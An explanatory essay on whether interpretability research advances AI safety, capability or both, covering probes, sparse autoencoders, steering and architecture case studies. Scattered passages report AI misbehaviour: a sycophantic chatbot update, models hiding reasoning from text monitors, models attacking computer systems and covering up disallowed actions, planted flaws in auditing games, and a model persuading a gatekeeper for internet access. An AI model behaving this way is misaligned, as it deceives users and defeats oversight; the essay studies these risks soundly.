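# Interpretability research between AI safety and AI capability

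## What interpretability, safety and capability research are

Interpretability research is the study of what happens inside AI models: what they have learned, how they use it, and why they give one answer rather than another. It usually counts as a branch of AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from causing harm. But *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) argues that interpretability can also identify why models fail, and this knowledge can help engineers build stronger models. So it is an open question whether interpretability belongs to safety research, capability research (the effort to make models able to do more), or both.

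Whether interpretability research serves safety, capability or both affects practical decisions. A doctoral student may want a project that makes AI safer without hastening more powerful systems. A foundation may be allowed to fund only safety work, and a laboratory may have to decide whether to publish findings about its own model. The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, point out that a field's borders also shape what its members read, whom they work with and whom the public treats as an expert. Safety funding is also scarce. Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, an agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, report that investment in capabilities continues to outpace safety efforts.

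### Why developers do not know what a model has learned

Today's AI models are neural networks. A network consists of layers of simple units called neurons, and each connection between neurons has a strength, a number called a weight. Text or an image enters the first layer as a list of numbers, each layer computes new numbers from the previous layer's, and the last layer gives the output. In a language model, the output is a probability for every possible next piece of text. The numbers computed along the way are called activations. They change with the input, while the weights stay fixed after training. Researchers call the weights and activations together the model's internals.

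Training sets the weights. The training program feeds the network an example, measures how far the output is from the right one, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. It repeats this with the next example. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a first stage, pre-training, that runs through billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. In a second stage, post-training, developers refine the result with selected examples and with rewards for good outputs.

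Developers choose the data, the shape of the network and the measure of error, but nobody writes a rule for translating French or recognising a dog. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn." Any rules the network learns are spread across its weights without labels.

Neural networks can learn strange rules. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) cites a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. The network used a Fourier transform, which represents numbers as waves, rather than adding and carrying as a person would, and researchers understood this only in retrospect. The paper also cites image models that identified fish partly by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. Such a model would do very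 well on a test set full of anglers' photographs. The basic case for looking inside models is that two of them can give the same answers on a test but compute them in quite different ways, one of which may fail when the inputs change.

### Explainability and mechanistic interpretability

Much of the older work is called explainability. The term overlaps heavily with "interpretability", but now mostly refers to explanations of particular outputs, often for the people those outputs affect. A typical example is the saliency map, a copy of an input image that highlights the pixels that most influenced a classifier's verdict. Barez and colleagues consider such methods useful for debugging and first checks, but object that a map of influential pixels doesn't show what the model did with them. Some of these methods also turned out to be insensitive to the model's parameters, which casts doubt on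 them as explanations of that model.

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to find the internal components and steps that produce a behaviour. According to Sharkey and colleagues, earlier researchers asked why a model had made one particular decision, whereas mechanistic researchers ask how it solves a whole class of problems. For Barez and colleagues, an analysis is mechanistic only if it deals with the model's internals and supports a claim about cause and effect. To support such a claim, a researcher has to intervene, for example by switching a component off and seeing whether the behaviour goes away. In practice, researchers use the term more loosely, and plenty of work described as mechanistic shows only a correlation.

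The mechanistic approach has recently revived the wider field. *From Interpretability to Control* (2026), a review of six years of the TrustNLP workshop on trustworthy language technology, counts 11 explainability papers in 2026, up from 2 in 2025, and attributes the revival to methods that examine model internals.

### How the main tools work

When a language model processes a sentence, its activations at a given layer and word form a list of numbers, *a*, often thousands long. Most of the tools below operate on *a*.

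A probe is a small classifier trained to detect one property. Activations go in, and a probability that the property is present comes out. To build a probe for "this claim is false", a researcher runs the model on many true and false claims, stores the activations with their labels, and fits a formula such as

p = σ(*w* · *a* + b)

Here *w* is a list of weights, one for each number in *a*; b is a constant; and σ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. The probe takes little compute and doesn't change the model. But it shows only that the information can be read from *a*, and the model may not use it.

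A probe also requires the researcher to know in advance what to look for. One way around this is to examine neurons one at a time and note what each responds to, but early researchers who did so found that many neurons respond strongly to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so concepts have to share neurons. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns across many neurons that each correspond to a recognisable concept. A feature can be pictured as a direction in the space of possible activations, with a number for how strongly a given list of activations points in that direction.

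A sparse autoencoder is a tool for finding many features at once, without labels. Activations go in, and a short list of active features comes out, each with a strength. It is itself a small neural network with two halves. In its common form the first half turns *a* into a much longer list, *f* = ReLU(*Wa* + *b*), where ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The second half tries to rebuild the original from that list, giving *â* = *Vf* + *c*. Training adjusts *W*, *V*, *b* and *c* to make the following sum small:

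‖*a* − *â*‖² + λ Σ *f*ᵢ

The first term is the error of the copy. The second grows with the total strength of the active features, so it pushes most entries of *f* to zero, and the constant λ sets how much accuracy to give up for a shorter list. The tool does not name the features, so a person, or nowadays another language model, proposes a description of each one based on the passages where it is strongest. Researchers have extracted millions of features from large models in this way, but Barez and colleagues warn that many may be illusory or play no causal part in what the model does.

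Steering changes a model's activations while it runs, and so changes the text it produces. In the simplest version, the researcher replaces the activations *a* with *a* + α*v*, where *v* is a chosen direction, perhaps taken from a probe or a sparse autoencoder, and α sets the strength. A negative α suppresses the concept that *v* represents. The weights don't change, so the effect ends when the researcher stops adding *v*. Steering also supplies some of the causal evidence that a probe lacks. If steering along the "false claim" direction changes how the model treats claims, the direction has some influence on that behaviour, though this falls well short of explaining the mechanism.

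### Safety, alignment and capability

In their glossary, Bengio and colleagues define a safe AI system as one that is unlikely to cause harm, whether through malicious misuse or malfunction. Safety research is work meant to make systems safer in this sense. Alignment is a narrower term, which they define as a system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms, where the humans may be the developers, the users, a community or society as a whole. A model can be well aligned with a user who is planning a fraud, which is one reason alignment alone does not make a system safe.

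Capabilities are the tasks a system can perform and how well it performs them. Capability research aims to make models perform more tasks, or perform them better or more cheaply. General capability is the part that matters for the debate over interpretability. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) relates it to accuracy on typical tasks, reasoning on typical problems and sequential decision-making in typical environments.

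Hendrycks and Mazeika also use the term "capabilities externality" for a gain in general capability that comes as a side effect of safety work. Two changes to a model can both raise its score on a safety measure, while only one also makes it more capable across the board. Their example is truthfulness. A model can become more truthful because it knows more facts, which is plainly a gain in capability, or because it reports its uncertainty and beliefs more honestly, which is much less of one. Hendrycks and Mazeika do not regard capabilities externalities as bad in themselves. More capable models avoid some failures but can do more damage in others, so the net effect on safety is unclear, and they want safety researchers to show that safety has improved relative to capability.

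### Three senses of "belonging" to safety

People who disagree over whether a piece of interpretability work is safety research often agree about the work itself but classify it differently. Some judge by the researcher's purpose, others by the effect of the result or the institution that funds the work.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue for defining AI safety research by its purpose, which must be to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. They favor this definition mainly because it includes research on bias and privacy as well as research on catastrophes. It also allows one project to belong to several fields, but it excludes some work on explanation. If a bank's system refuses someone a loan, the bank may owe that person an explanation out of respect, or so that they can contest the decision, and neither aim has to involve reducing future harm. A project's purpose is also hard to check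 from outside, and a researcher can sincerely intend to reduce harm but be wrong about what the work will do.

The test of effect judges research by its results, whatever the motive. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) defines AI safety as a set of research goals that are "empirically separable from generic capabilities advancements". Under this strict definition, a method that made models much less accident-prone only by making them more capable would fail, because ordinary progress would have brought the same benefit. Effects are also hard to know at the time of publication. *Representation Engineering* (2023), which popularised one family of steering methods, assesses its own balance between safety and capability. It argues that the work does not broadly improve general capabilities, because the underlying model is fixed and only its behaviour is nudged. That seems a fair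 description of the method as published, but it cannot cover what other people go on to build with it.

The institutional test counts research as safety research if a safety team does it or a safety budget pays for it. Few people would defend this as a definition, but it is the easiest test to apply, and it often decides what counts as safety research in practice because organizations have to label their budgets and jobs. Its weakness is that work can keep the safety label after the reason for the label no longer holds. Ren and colleagues observe that many labs treat alignment as a safety direction, although a lab can raise its scores on common alignment benchmarks without advancing safety.

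The tests can give different results for the same work, as a hypothetical case shows. Mara works on the team that makes a company's coding assistant faster and more useful, and the product budget pays her salary. She worries that the assistant occasionally deletes a user's files. She trains a probe on its activations and finds that the deletions happen when the activations no longer track which folder the assistant is working in. She then retrains the assistant on examples in which the folder keeps changing. Deletions fall by half, and the assistant completes a fifth more of its ordinary tasks, because the same error had been interfering with those too.

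Mara's work is safety research if classified by its purpose, but capability research if classified by the team she works on. Its effects are some of each, and whether the balance improved depends on how one weighs fewer deleted files against a more capable agent. If the company moved Mara to its safety team, the classification by team would change even though the work stayed the same.

Interpretability is especially prone to this kind of confusion because its practitioners have mixed purposes. In their 2023 survey *AI Alignment*, Ji, Qiu and colleagues distinguished interpretability research aimed at deploying AI systems safely from research aimed at a complete science of neural networks, but added that the line blurs because mechanistic interpretability researchers pursue both. Three years later, Barez and colleagues listed scientific curiosity alongside safety as a reason to do the work,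 and called the assumption that mechanistic understanding leads directly to safer systems largely untested.

Even the word "understanding" can cover both safety and capability aims. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or to reach other practical goals, such as controlling the network more precisely or improving network design. Their list of the field's goals likewise includes both better training and monitoring for signs of dangerous behaviour. A researcher working from that list could truthfully tell both a safety funder and a product team that the same project serves their goals.

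## Why one explanation of a model can serve both goals

The argument that interpretability serves both safety and capability starts when someone sees a model fail. A researcher finds the cause inside the model, and an engineer fixes it. The model then fails less often, which makes it both more useful and less dangerous. Mara's repair of her coding assistant followed this pattern.

Each step depends on an assumption. The failure has to become visible before it does serious harm. Existing tools have to be able to find its cause, and knowing the cause has to help fix the failure. The failure also has to matter for both safety and capability, or the repair will advance only one of them.

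Eric Ho applies the argument to a case in Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability*. In April 2025 an update made ChatGPT flatter its users extravagantly and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI's expert testers had felt before the release that something was off, but the problem became clear only when users reported it. Ho argues that good debugging tools might have let OpenAI trace the testers' unease to a root cause in time. Extreme flattery makes a chatbot's advice poor and risky, so the fix would have served both goals. But his claim is about tools that OpenAI did not have, and Goodfire's business is building them.

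### Goals that designers cannot fully specify

Safety and capability both suffer when designers leave something out of a system's objective, which is one reason to expect the two goals to overlap. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) argue that a machine-learning system needs an explanation when the formal statement of its problem is incomplete. Many systems, such as ad servers, postal code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance, work without one, either because errors have no significant consequences or because engineers have studied the problem so well in real use that they trust an imperfect system.

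"Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning" distinguishes incompleteness from uncertainty. An estimate of a missile's location may be uncertain, but an engineer can quantify the uncertainty and reason about it. Nobody can do that for a consideration that the designers omitted. Safety is one example of incompleteness, because no one can list every scenario in which a complex system might fail. Another is a clinical system that optimizes cholesterol control but ignores whether patients will keep to the treatment. Such a system could score well on its objective while recommending drugs that patients soon stop taking. An explanation that exposed the omission would help both a company that wants a better product and a hospital that wants to protect its patients.

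Doshi-Velez and Kim claim only that explanations are one way to make such gaps visible. Someone still has to recognise the gap and decide how to fill it. Doshi-Velez and Kim also list cases in which two well-defined goals compete, such as privacy and prediction quality. An explanation can clarify the trade-off, but the repair may still improve one goal at the expense of the other.

### Amodei's case for urgency

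In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues that the opacity of AI models causes both safety risks and lost uses. In his account, developers who cannot see a model's mechanisms cannot predict harmful behaviour well enough to rule it out, and they have to discover jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions, one at a time. Companies also avoid using AI in high-stakes finance and safety-critical settings because they cannot set firm limits on its errors. Opacity can be a legal barrier to using AI for mortgage decisions, because the law requires lenders to be able to explain them. Amodei adds that Anthropic will try to turn interpretability into a commercial advantage, and he invites competitors who dislike this to invest in it too.

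Amodei would "bet strongly" that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced models within 5 to 10 years. But he thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. He therefore described a race between interpretability and model intelligence, and gave Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027.

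Commercial demand helps his case because it gives companies a reason other than safety to pay for interpretability. But it also complicates the race, because any interpretability findings that make models more capable cancel out some of the time they gain for safety.

### From failure to cause to fix

The premise that failures become visible is weakest for the failures that worry safety researchers most. Amodei compares testing a model for deception by its behaviour to asking people whether they are terrorists. The answers carry some information, but nobody should rely on them. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2, an Anthropic model, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. People who monitor such a model by reading its text will therefore miss more of its reasoning. In these cases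 interpretability has to reveal the failure as well as explain it.

Researchers have tested whether interpretability tools can help people find a flaw in a model. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Hubinger, 2019) describes an "auditing game" from the OpenAI team that Olah, a pioneer of mechanistic interpretability, then led. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities.) One researcher secretly alters a network, for example by making it label any image with both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another has to work out the change using only interpretability tools, without seeing any of the errors. Amodei reports a later exercise at Anthropic in which one team planted a flaw in a model and several others found it, some with the help of interpretability tools. That is encouraging, but the investigators knew there was a flaw to find, and not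 every successful team needed the tools.

Finding the cause of a failure is also difficult. Anthropic identified more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, but Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. By those figures, the researchers had mapped about 3% at most, and the cause of a failure could easily lie in the rest. Two leading teams have since turned away from complete explanations. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that their group at Google DeepMind had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific problems directly. A year later, Lindsey described a similar shift at Anthropic, towards work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

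These changes make it less likely that researchers will be able to read every cause off a finished map, but the argument for dual use requires only that they find the cause of one failure at a time. Lindsey names this as a current priority. Claude models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions, and Anthropic's interpretability team now helps investigate why.

Knowing the cause of a problem may still not lead to a repair. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* reports growing concern that much of the field's work has had no practical impact. It proposes judging research by the concrete decisions and interventions it makes possible outside interpretability. Some obvious repairs also fail. McGrath (2026), in Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, gives the example of a model that trains on mathematics written in pirate slang and learns both.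 Even if an engineer knows which direction in the activations represents pirate speech, removing it from every training update doesn't work, because the data still reward the slang and training finds another way to represent it.

Engineers can also repair some failures without knowing the internal cause. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents work on ten failures, including deception, excessive flattery and compliance with jailbreaks. The agents searched the literature, proposed training methods and data, and pursued whatever improved scores on public safety benchmarks. Their best methods significantly reduced all ten failures, largely preserved general capability, and also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The agents did better than twenty-eight experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

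This weakens the case for interpretability where a good benchmark exists, since trial and error may be enough. The result matters less for failures that nobody has learned to measure, and Chen and colleagues limit their claim to well-characterised failures. They also improved safety while general capability stayed roughly the same, so the two goals did not advance together.

### Average performance and the worst case

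Even a successful repair may advance one goal much more than the other. Suppose a company tests a customer-service assistant on 100,000 requests and it gets 1,000 wrong. An interpretability team traces some of the errors to two causes. The assistant confuses the day and the month in some dates, which causes 400 errors. It also misreads one rare combination of instructions as a command to erase an account, which causes only one error but deletes a customer's records.

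Let *e*ᵢ be 1 if the assistant gets request *i* wrong and 0 otherwise, let *c*ᵢ be the cost of that error, and let *n* be the number of requests. Then

accuracy = 1 − (1/*n*) Σ *e*ᵢ

total cost = Σ *c*ᵢ*e*ᵢ

worst error = max *c*ᵢ*e*ᵢ

Accuracy counts every error equally, regardless of its cost. If an ordinary error costs $1 of someone's time and the lost records cost $50,000, the two repairs compare as follows.

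| | Accuracy | Total cost of errors | Worst single error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any repair | 99.000% | $50,999 | $50,000 |
| After fixing the dates | 99.400% | $50,599 | $50,000 |
| After fixing the deletion | 99.001% | $999 | $1 |

Both a capability team and a safety team would want to fix the date error, because doing so raises accuracy by 0.4 percentage points and spares 400 customers a small harm. The two goals differ on the deletion, because fixing it removes 98% of the total harm but raises accuracy by only 0.001 points. Chance alone would typically shift the score on a fresh test of the same size by about 0.03 points, thirty times as much, so a team that judged its work by accuracy would not notice the improvement.

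The deletion is also hard to find by testing. If it occurs once in 100,000 requests on average, a test of 1,000 requests has about a 1% chance of including it, and a test of 100,000 would miss it more than a third of the time. But an assistant that handles a million requests a day would delete about ten customers' records daily.

The researcher Richard Ngo argues in *Defining alignment research* that most machine-learning research aims to improve average performance, whereas alignment researchers mainly want to prevent the worst misbehaviour, which may be very rare. He compares this with computer security. In principle every software engineer could build secure systems by default, but in practice security takes different skills and rarely happens unless a team makes it a priority. Ngo also sees a lot of pressure to sacrifice worst-case performance for average performance. If the only way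 to prevent the deletion also made the assistant refuse 300 harmless requests, accuracy would fall to 98.7%, and a product team might well reject the change.

The distinction is only a tendency. A company that sells the assistant has strong commercial reasons to stop it from deleting records, whatever its accuracy score. Rare and common errors can also share a cause, as they did in Mara's assistant. A reviewer of Ngo's post prefers to contrast "robust" methods with "fragile" ones, partly because it is unclear which situations an average should cover. Fragile methods are good enough when engineers can tolerate failures and correct the system after each one, while robust methods are necessary when even one failure is too many. By that standard, a company could reasonably fix date errors as customers report them, but it should find the deletion problem before release.

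### Kross's criterion for dangerous interpretability

Some critics think that interpretability research can do net harm. Nicholas Kross (2023), in *Why and When Interpretability Work is Dangerous*, calls such work dangerous when it enhances a system's overall capabilities without making the system more aligned with human goals. As rules of thumb, Kross considers research dangerous if it gives a clearer picture of a model's processing but no reliable way to change it, or if it makes powerful models easier to train. Research is less dangerous if people use it to steer a model, or to make a model safer but somewhat less powerful. Kross explains the emphasis on control with an analogy in which passengers in a self-driving car that is about to hit a wall gain nothing from a better prediction of the angle of impact.

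The rules don't quite match the definition. A finding that made training cheaper and also improved alignment would be dangerous under the rule about training, but not under the definition. When a commenter raised the mismatch, Kross replied that most interpretability work makes it more efficient to train or use increasingly powerful models, so both senses of "dangerous" apply. That is an empirical claim, and the essay gives little evidence for it. Kross also concedes that in practice interpretability work often seemed to be ignored or not very useful.

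The assumption that control is safe is also questionable. One commenter pointed out that steering could help someone mass-produce ideologically consistent fake news. Kross largely agreed and described a scenario in which powerful people use an AI they control to entrench themselves. Another commenter worried that a model might more easily persuade a human gatekeeper to grant it something, such as internet access, if the gatekeeper could check its statements with interpretability tools.

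A broader critique from the same year, *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, warns that using interpretability successfully for safety could also help capabilities. This is the same dual-purpose argument, but it counts the capability benefit as a harm. Whether it is one depends on how much danger one expects from more capable models, and studying any particular model's internals won't settle that.

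### Whether the two categories are too broad

Kross's criterion assumes that people can tell which findings add capability and which add alignment, but Ngo doubts this. Good research often connects distant subjects in ways nobody foresees. For example, physicists who studied the motion of the stars ended up with laws for objects on Earth. Alignment researchers also disagree over which effects are good, because they consider different dangers likely. Much machine-learning research improves performance only on narrow tasks, which Ngo would count as neither alignment nor general capability.

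Ngo therefore classifies research by its approach, using two scales. One runs from average-case to worst-case work, and the other from engineering, through the study of behaviour, to the study of the cognition behind it. Capability research sits near the average-case, engineering corner, and alignment research near the worst-case, cognition corner. All interpretability falls under cognition, but Ngo places work on individual concepts at the average-case end and mechanistic interpretability in the middle of that scale. He admits that exact placements are subjective. Researchers can apply his scheme before knowing any results, though it predicts their effects only loosely.

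*Deconfusing "Capabilities vs. Alignment"*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the usual debate reduces too much to two quantities. Its author divides capability gains into improvements within the current paradigm, such as better settings for an existing kind of network, and discoveries that create a new paradigm, such as a better architecture. The author guesses that most interpretability work does little for improvements within the current paradigm, because engineers adjust and retest their models faster than the tools can inform them. Tools for visualising training are an exception, since they often speed up that cycle. The effect of interpretability on new paradigms is harder to predict. The author can imagine a result that hints at better performance, after which many other researchers take up the subject and find far more.

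The post also covers what would have happened without the finding. Capability researchers who take up an interpretability result stop doing other work, which might have advanced capabilities more. Any confident verdict on a whole field therefore seems premature. Funders still have to choose between projects, though, and the post gives them better questions to ask about each one but no way to answer them.

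### Deliberate design

Olah's case for interpretability accepts that it may speed up progress. In Hubinger's account, which he stresses is his own interpretation of Olah's views, Olah wanted to change how people build AI. Researchers mostly tried many techniques on benchmarks and kept whatever worked. With much better interpretability tools, they could design systems deliberately, using what they learned about why a model works to improve it. They would then also understand when it was likely to fail.

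Olah also expected a cultural benefit. If partial understanding of models became normal, people would start to find their remaining ignorance alarming. Similarly, someone who has only seen bridges built by piling up wood may not realize what could go wrong with a bigger bridge, but after seeing a proper structural analysis, they would notice when a bridge lacked one.

Hubinger raises the objection that interpretability would speed up capabilities, and answers that it probably would. Olah is betting that this harm will come only if the benefit does too. If designing networks by understanding how they work beats automated search for better networks, AI will advance faster, but the field will also switch to a method that makes alignment easier. If it doesn't, interpretability won't be what speeds AI up, and it will still be useful for auditing.

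The bet leaves out an intermediate outcome. Interpretability could yield a few tricks that improve models without persuading anyone to give up trial and error. Capabilities would then advance within the current paradigm, without the change in method that was supposed to justify that advance. The argument doesn't rule this out, and it would require less from the field than the transformation Olah hoped for.

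McGrath makes the current version of this argument. He describes today's training as expensive "guess-and-check", in which developers train a model, evaluate it, adjust the setup and start again. He proposes using interpretability to see what a model would learn from each example and then choosing which lessons to keep. He expects this one technique to improve the alignment of the training process and to let models learn from far fewer examples when people give feedback in ordinary language.

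McGrath responds to the worry that interpretability could help create superintelligence by saying that Goodfire is not trying to build one. He says the company wants to extract knowledge from specialised scientific models and, because others are racing ahead, to speed up work on alignment techniques that might keep pace. Whatever Goodfire's purpose, the effects depend on who else adopts the technique, and a way to learn from fewer examples would be valuable to any company training a more powerful model.

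## How interpretability findings have improved models

Interpretability's record is part of the evidence on whether it speeds up capability research. Since 2013, researchers have used findings about models' internals to redesign an image classifier, to build more efficient substitutes for the most computationally demanding part of language models, and to make models generate text faster. These changes did improve the models, but it is often unclear whether engineers needed the findings to make them.

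### Two faults in an image classifier

In 2012 a neural network by Alex Krizhevsky and colleagues beat every rival at classifying ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) tried to work out why it did so well and how to improve it.

Krizhevsky's network slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. Each filter responds to one kind of pattern, such as an edge or a texture. The designers choose the size of the filters and their stride, which is the number of pixels a filter moves at each step.

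To see what a filter had learned, Zeiler and Fergus ran an image through the network, picked one activation and set all the others in that layer to zero. They then ran the network's operations in reverse, layer by layer, back to pixels. This produced a picture of whatever in the image had caused the activation. One filter in the fifth layer responded to the grass behind objects rather than to the objects.

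This method exposed two faults in Krizhevsky's design. The filters in the first layer picked up very fine detail and very broad shading but little in between. The second layer showed aliasing, or false patterns, because the first layer's stride of 4 sampled the image too coarsely. Zeiler and Fergus cut the first layer's filters from 11 by 11 pixels to 7 by 7 and its stride from 4 to 2.

They counted an error whenever the right category was not among the network's five best guesses. Their copy of Krizhevsky's network had an error rate of 18.1%. The redesigned network's was 16.5%, about 800 fewer mistakes on 50,000 test photographs. Combining several networks lowered the rate to 14.8%, the best published result at the time, though competitors beat it within the year.

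The visualisations may not account for the whole 1.6 points. Krizhevsky had split his network between two graphics chips, which left some connections out of the third to fifth layers, and the new version restored them. Zeiler and Fergus gained another half a point just by making those layers wider. Filter size and stride are ordinary settings that an engineer could have adjusted by trial and error. The pictures showed Zeiler and Fergus which settings to change, and probably saved them some long experiments, since training one network took 12 days.

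### Induction heads

The best-documented case of a finding about model internals leading to a new architecture began with safety research. Most language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and move information between them through attention. For each token, the model computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query with the keys of the tokens before it, then adds up those tokens' values, giving the most weight to the closest matches. Each layer has several parts, called attention heads, that each make their own comparison in parallel.

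*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied attention heads that continue a pattern from earlier in the text. Suppose a story mentions "Priya Raman" once and later reaches "Priya" again. A head in an early layer has already marked every token with the token before it, so "Raman" carries a mark for "Priya". At the second "Priya", a head in a later layer, called the induction head, finds the token with that mark and makes "Raman" more likely as the next word. This works even for names that never appeared in the training data, because the induction head follows a general rule instead of a memorised list of pairs.

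Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning, a model's ability to use what is in its prompt without any change to its weights. They measured this ability by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In-context learning improved sharply early in training, just when induction heads formed. When the team altered the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the timing of the improvement changed too. Switching the heads off in small models greatly reduced in-context learning. For large models, the team's evidence was only correlational.

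The team gave safety reasons for this work. In-context learning makes it harder to predict what a model will do after a long prompt, and since some abilities appear suddenly in training, dangerous behaviour might too. But the first prominent use of the finding was to make language models cheaper, which is one reason some researchers question whether to publish such results.

### Cheaper substitutes for attention

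Attention is expensive on long texts. The model compares every token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. A state-space model avoids this by keeping a running summary *x* of fixed size, which it updates with each new token *u*:

*x*ᵢ = *Ax*ᵢ₋₁ + *Bu*ᵢ

*y*ᵢ = *Cx*ᵢ + *Du*ᵢ

Here *y* is the layer's output, and training sets the matrices *A*, *B*, *C* and *D*. The amount of computation grows only slightly faster than the length of the text. But in 2022 such models were clearly worse than transformers at predicting language.

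Nine months after the induction-head study, *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao et al., 2022) used it to find out why. The paper tested small models on two toy tasks that Olsson's team had linked to in-context learning. In the induction-head task, a random sequence contains a special marker. When the marker appears again at the end, the model has to give the token that followed it the first time. In associative recall, the model reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1" and, when given "a" again, has to answer "2".

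The existing state-space models did badly. Fu and colleagues concluded that they lacked two abilities: remembering the token that follows a particular event, and comparing tokens across a text. The team designed a new layer, H3, to supply both. In simplified form,

output = *Q* ⊙ SSM₂(SSM₁(*K*) ⊙ *V*)

*Q*, *K* and *V* are queries, keys and values, as in attention, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. SSM₁ is a state-space model that shifts its contents by one place at each step, so it always holds the last few tokens. SSM₂ can hold information throughout the text. In the recall example, SSM₁ still holds "a" when the model reaches "2", and multiplying by *V* passes the "2" into SSM₂. When "a" appears again, multiplying by *Q* retrieves the "2" as the answer.

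The table gives scores on the toy tasks and, for larger models with about 125 million weights, perplexity on ordinary web text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. S4D and Gated State Spaces are the older state-space models.

| Model | Induction-head task | Associative recall | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| S4D | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 |
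| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 |
| Transformer (attention) | 100% | 100% | 20.6 |
| Gated State Spaces with two attention layers | not reported | not reported | 19.8 |
| H3 with two attention layers | not reported | not reported | 19.6 |

H3 closed 3.0 points of the 3.4-point gap between Gated State Spaces and the transformer, which is good evidence that the toy tasks had revealed a real weakness. But the tasks were an imprecise guide, since S4D did better than Gated State Spaces on both of them and worse on real text.

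H3 with two attention layers beat the transformer by one point. Gated State Spaces, which had failed the toy tasks, also beat the transformer when given two attention layers, by 0.8 points, so the design based on induction heads adds only about 0.2 points once a model has a little attention. The H3 hybrids also generated text 2.4 times faster than transformers, but that gain came from the state-space form and a new algorithm for running it on graphics chips, neither of which depends on knowing about induction heads.

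Two months later, Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023), in *Hyena Hierarchy*, generalised the design. Hyena alternates two cheap operations. One is a long convolution, which mixes each token with all earlier ones according to a learned filter *h*, and the other is an entry-by-entry multiplication by a list *x* computed from the text:

*z*ⁿ⁺¹ = *x*ⁿ ⊙ (*h*ⁿ ∗ *z*ⁿ)

Here ∗ stands for convolution and *n* counts the steps. H3 is the special case with two steps and a particular kind of filter. Poli and colleagues made the recall and induction tasks harder, for instance by enlarging the vocabulary, and used them to compare candidate designs. From the results, they identified three properties of attention worth copying: the calculation depends on the text, the number of weights doesn't grow with the length of the text, and any two tokens can interact however far apart.

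On the hardest recall tasks, Hyena's filters scored more than 50 percentage points higher than other kinds of filter. A Hyena model with 335 million weights matched a transformer's perplexity with 20% less training computation. Hyena ran twice as fast as a highly optimised form of attention on texts of about 8,000 tokens, and 100 times as fast at 64,000. The speed comes from a standard, decades-old fast algorithm for convolutions. Interpretability helped Poli and colleagues find a fast operation that could also do what attention does, and let them use small models and toy tasks to reject poor designs before training full language models. They tested Hyena on language only below a billion weights, so the results did not show that it would match the largest transformers.

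Both designs have since been superseded. *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025), a survey of state-space models, credits H3 as the first to close most of the gap with attention in language modelling. But H3 applies the same fixed rule to every token, while later models such as Mamba adjust the rule for each token, which helps them store information selectively. The survey also traces later techniques for running these models efficiently back to H3's chip algorithm, the part of the project that owed least to interpretability.

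Researchers are still studying how induction heads form. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, found that in a simplified transformer, changes along only three dimensions account for the formation of an induction head, and that the time it takes to form grows with the square of the length of the text. Such results might one day help engineers train models faster, but nobody has shown this yet.

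### Stopping when the guess has settled

A transformer passes each token through every layer, even when the next word is obvious. Early exit saves computation by stopping partway. This is attractive because interpretability researchers have observed that a model's prediction often stops changing well before the last layer.

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in *interpreting GPT* (2020). In the last step of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, a matrix turns the final layer's activations into a probability for each of 50,257 tokens. The logit lens applies the same matrix to the activations of earlier layers, as if the model had stopped there. The first layers often give nonsense, the next ones give words of roughly the right type, and the middle layers usually give a fair guess that later layers refine. Nostalgebraist suggested that this might point to a better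 way of generating text, but did not work one out.

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) studied how a transformer's guesses about the next word change from layer to layer. They focused on the feed-forward layers, which sit between the attention steps and process each token separately. They broke the output of these layers into thousands of small updates, many of which raise the probability of words for one concept, such as breakfast. They used the term "saturation event" for the point after which the top guess no longer changes.

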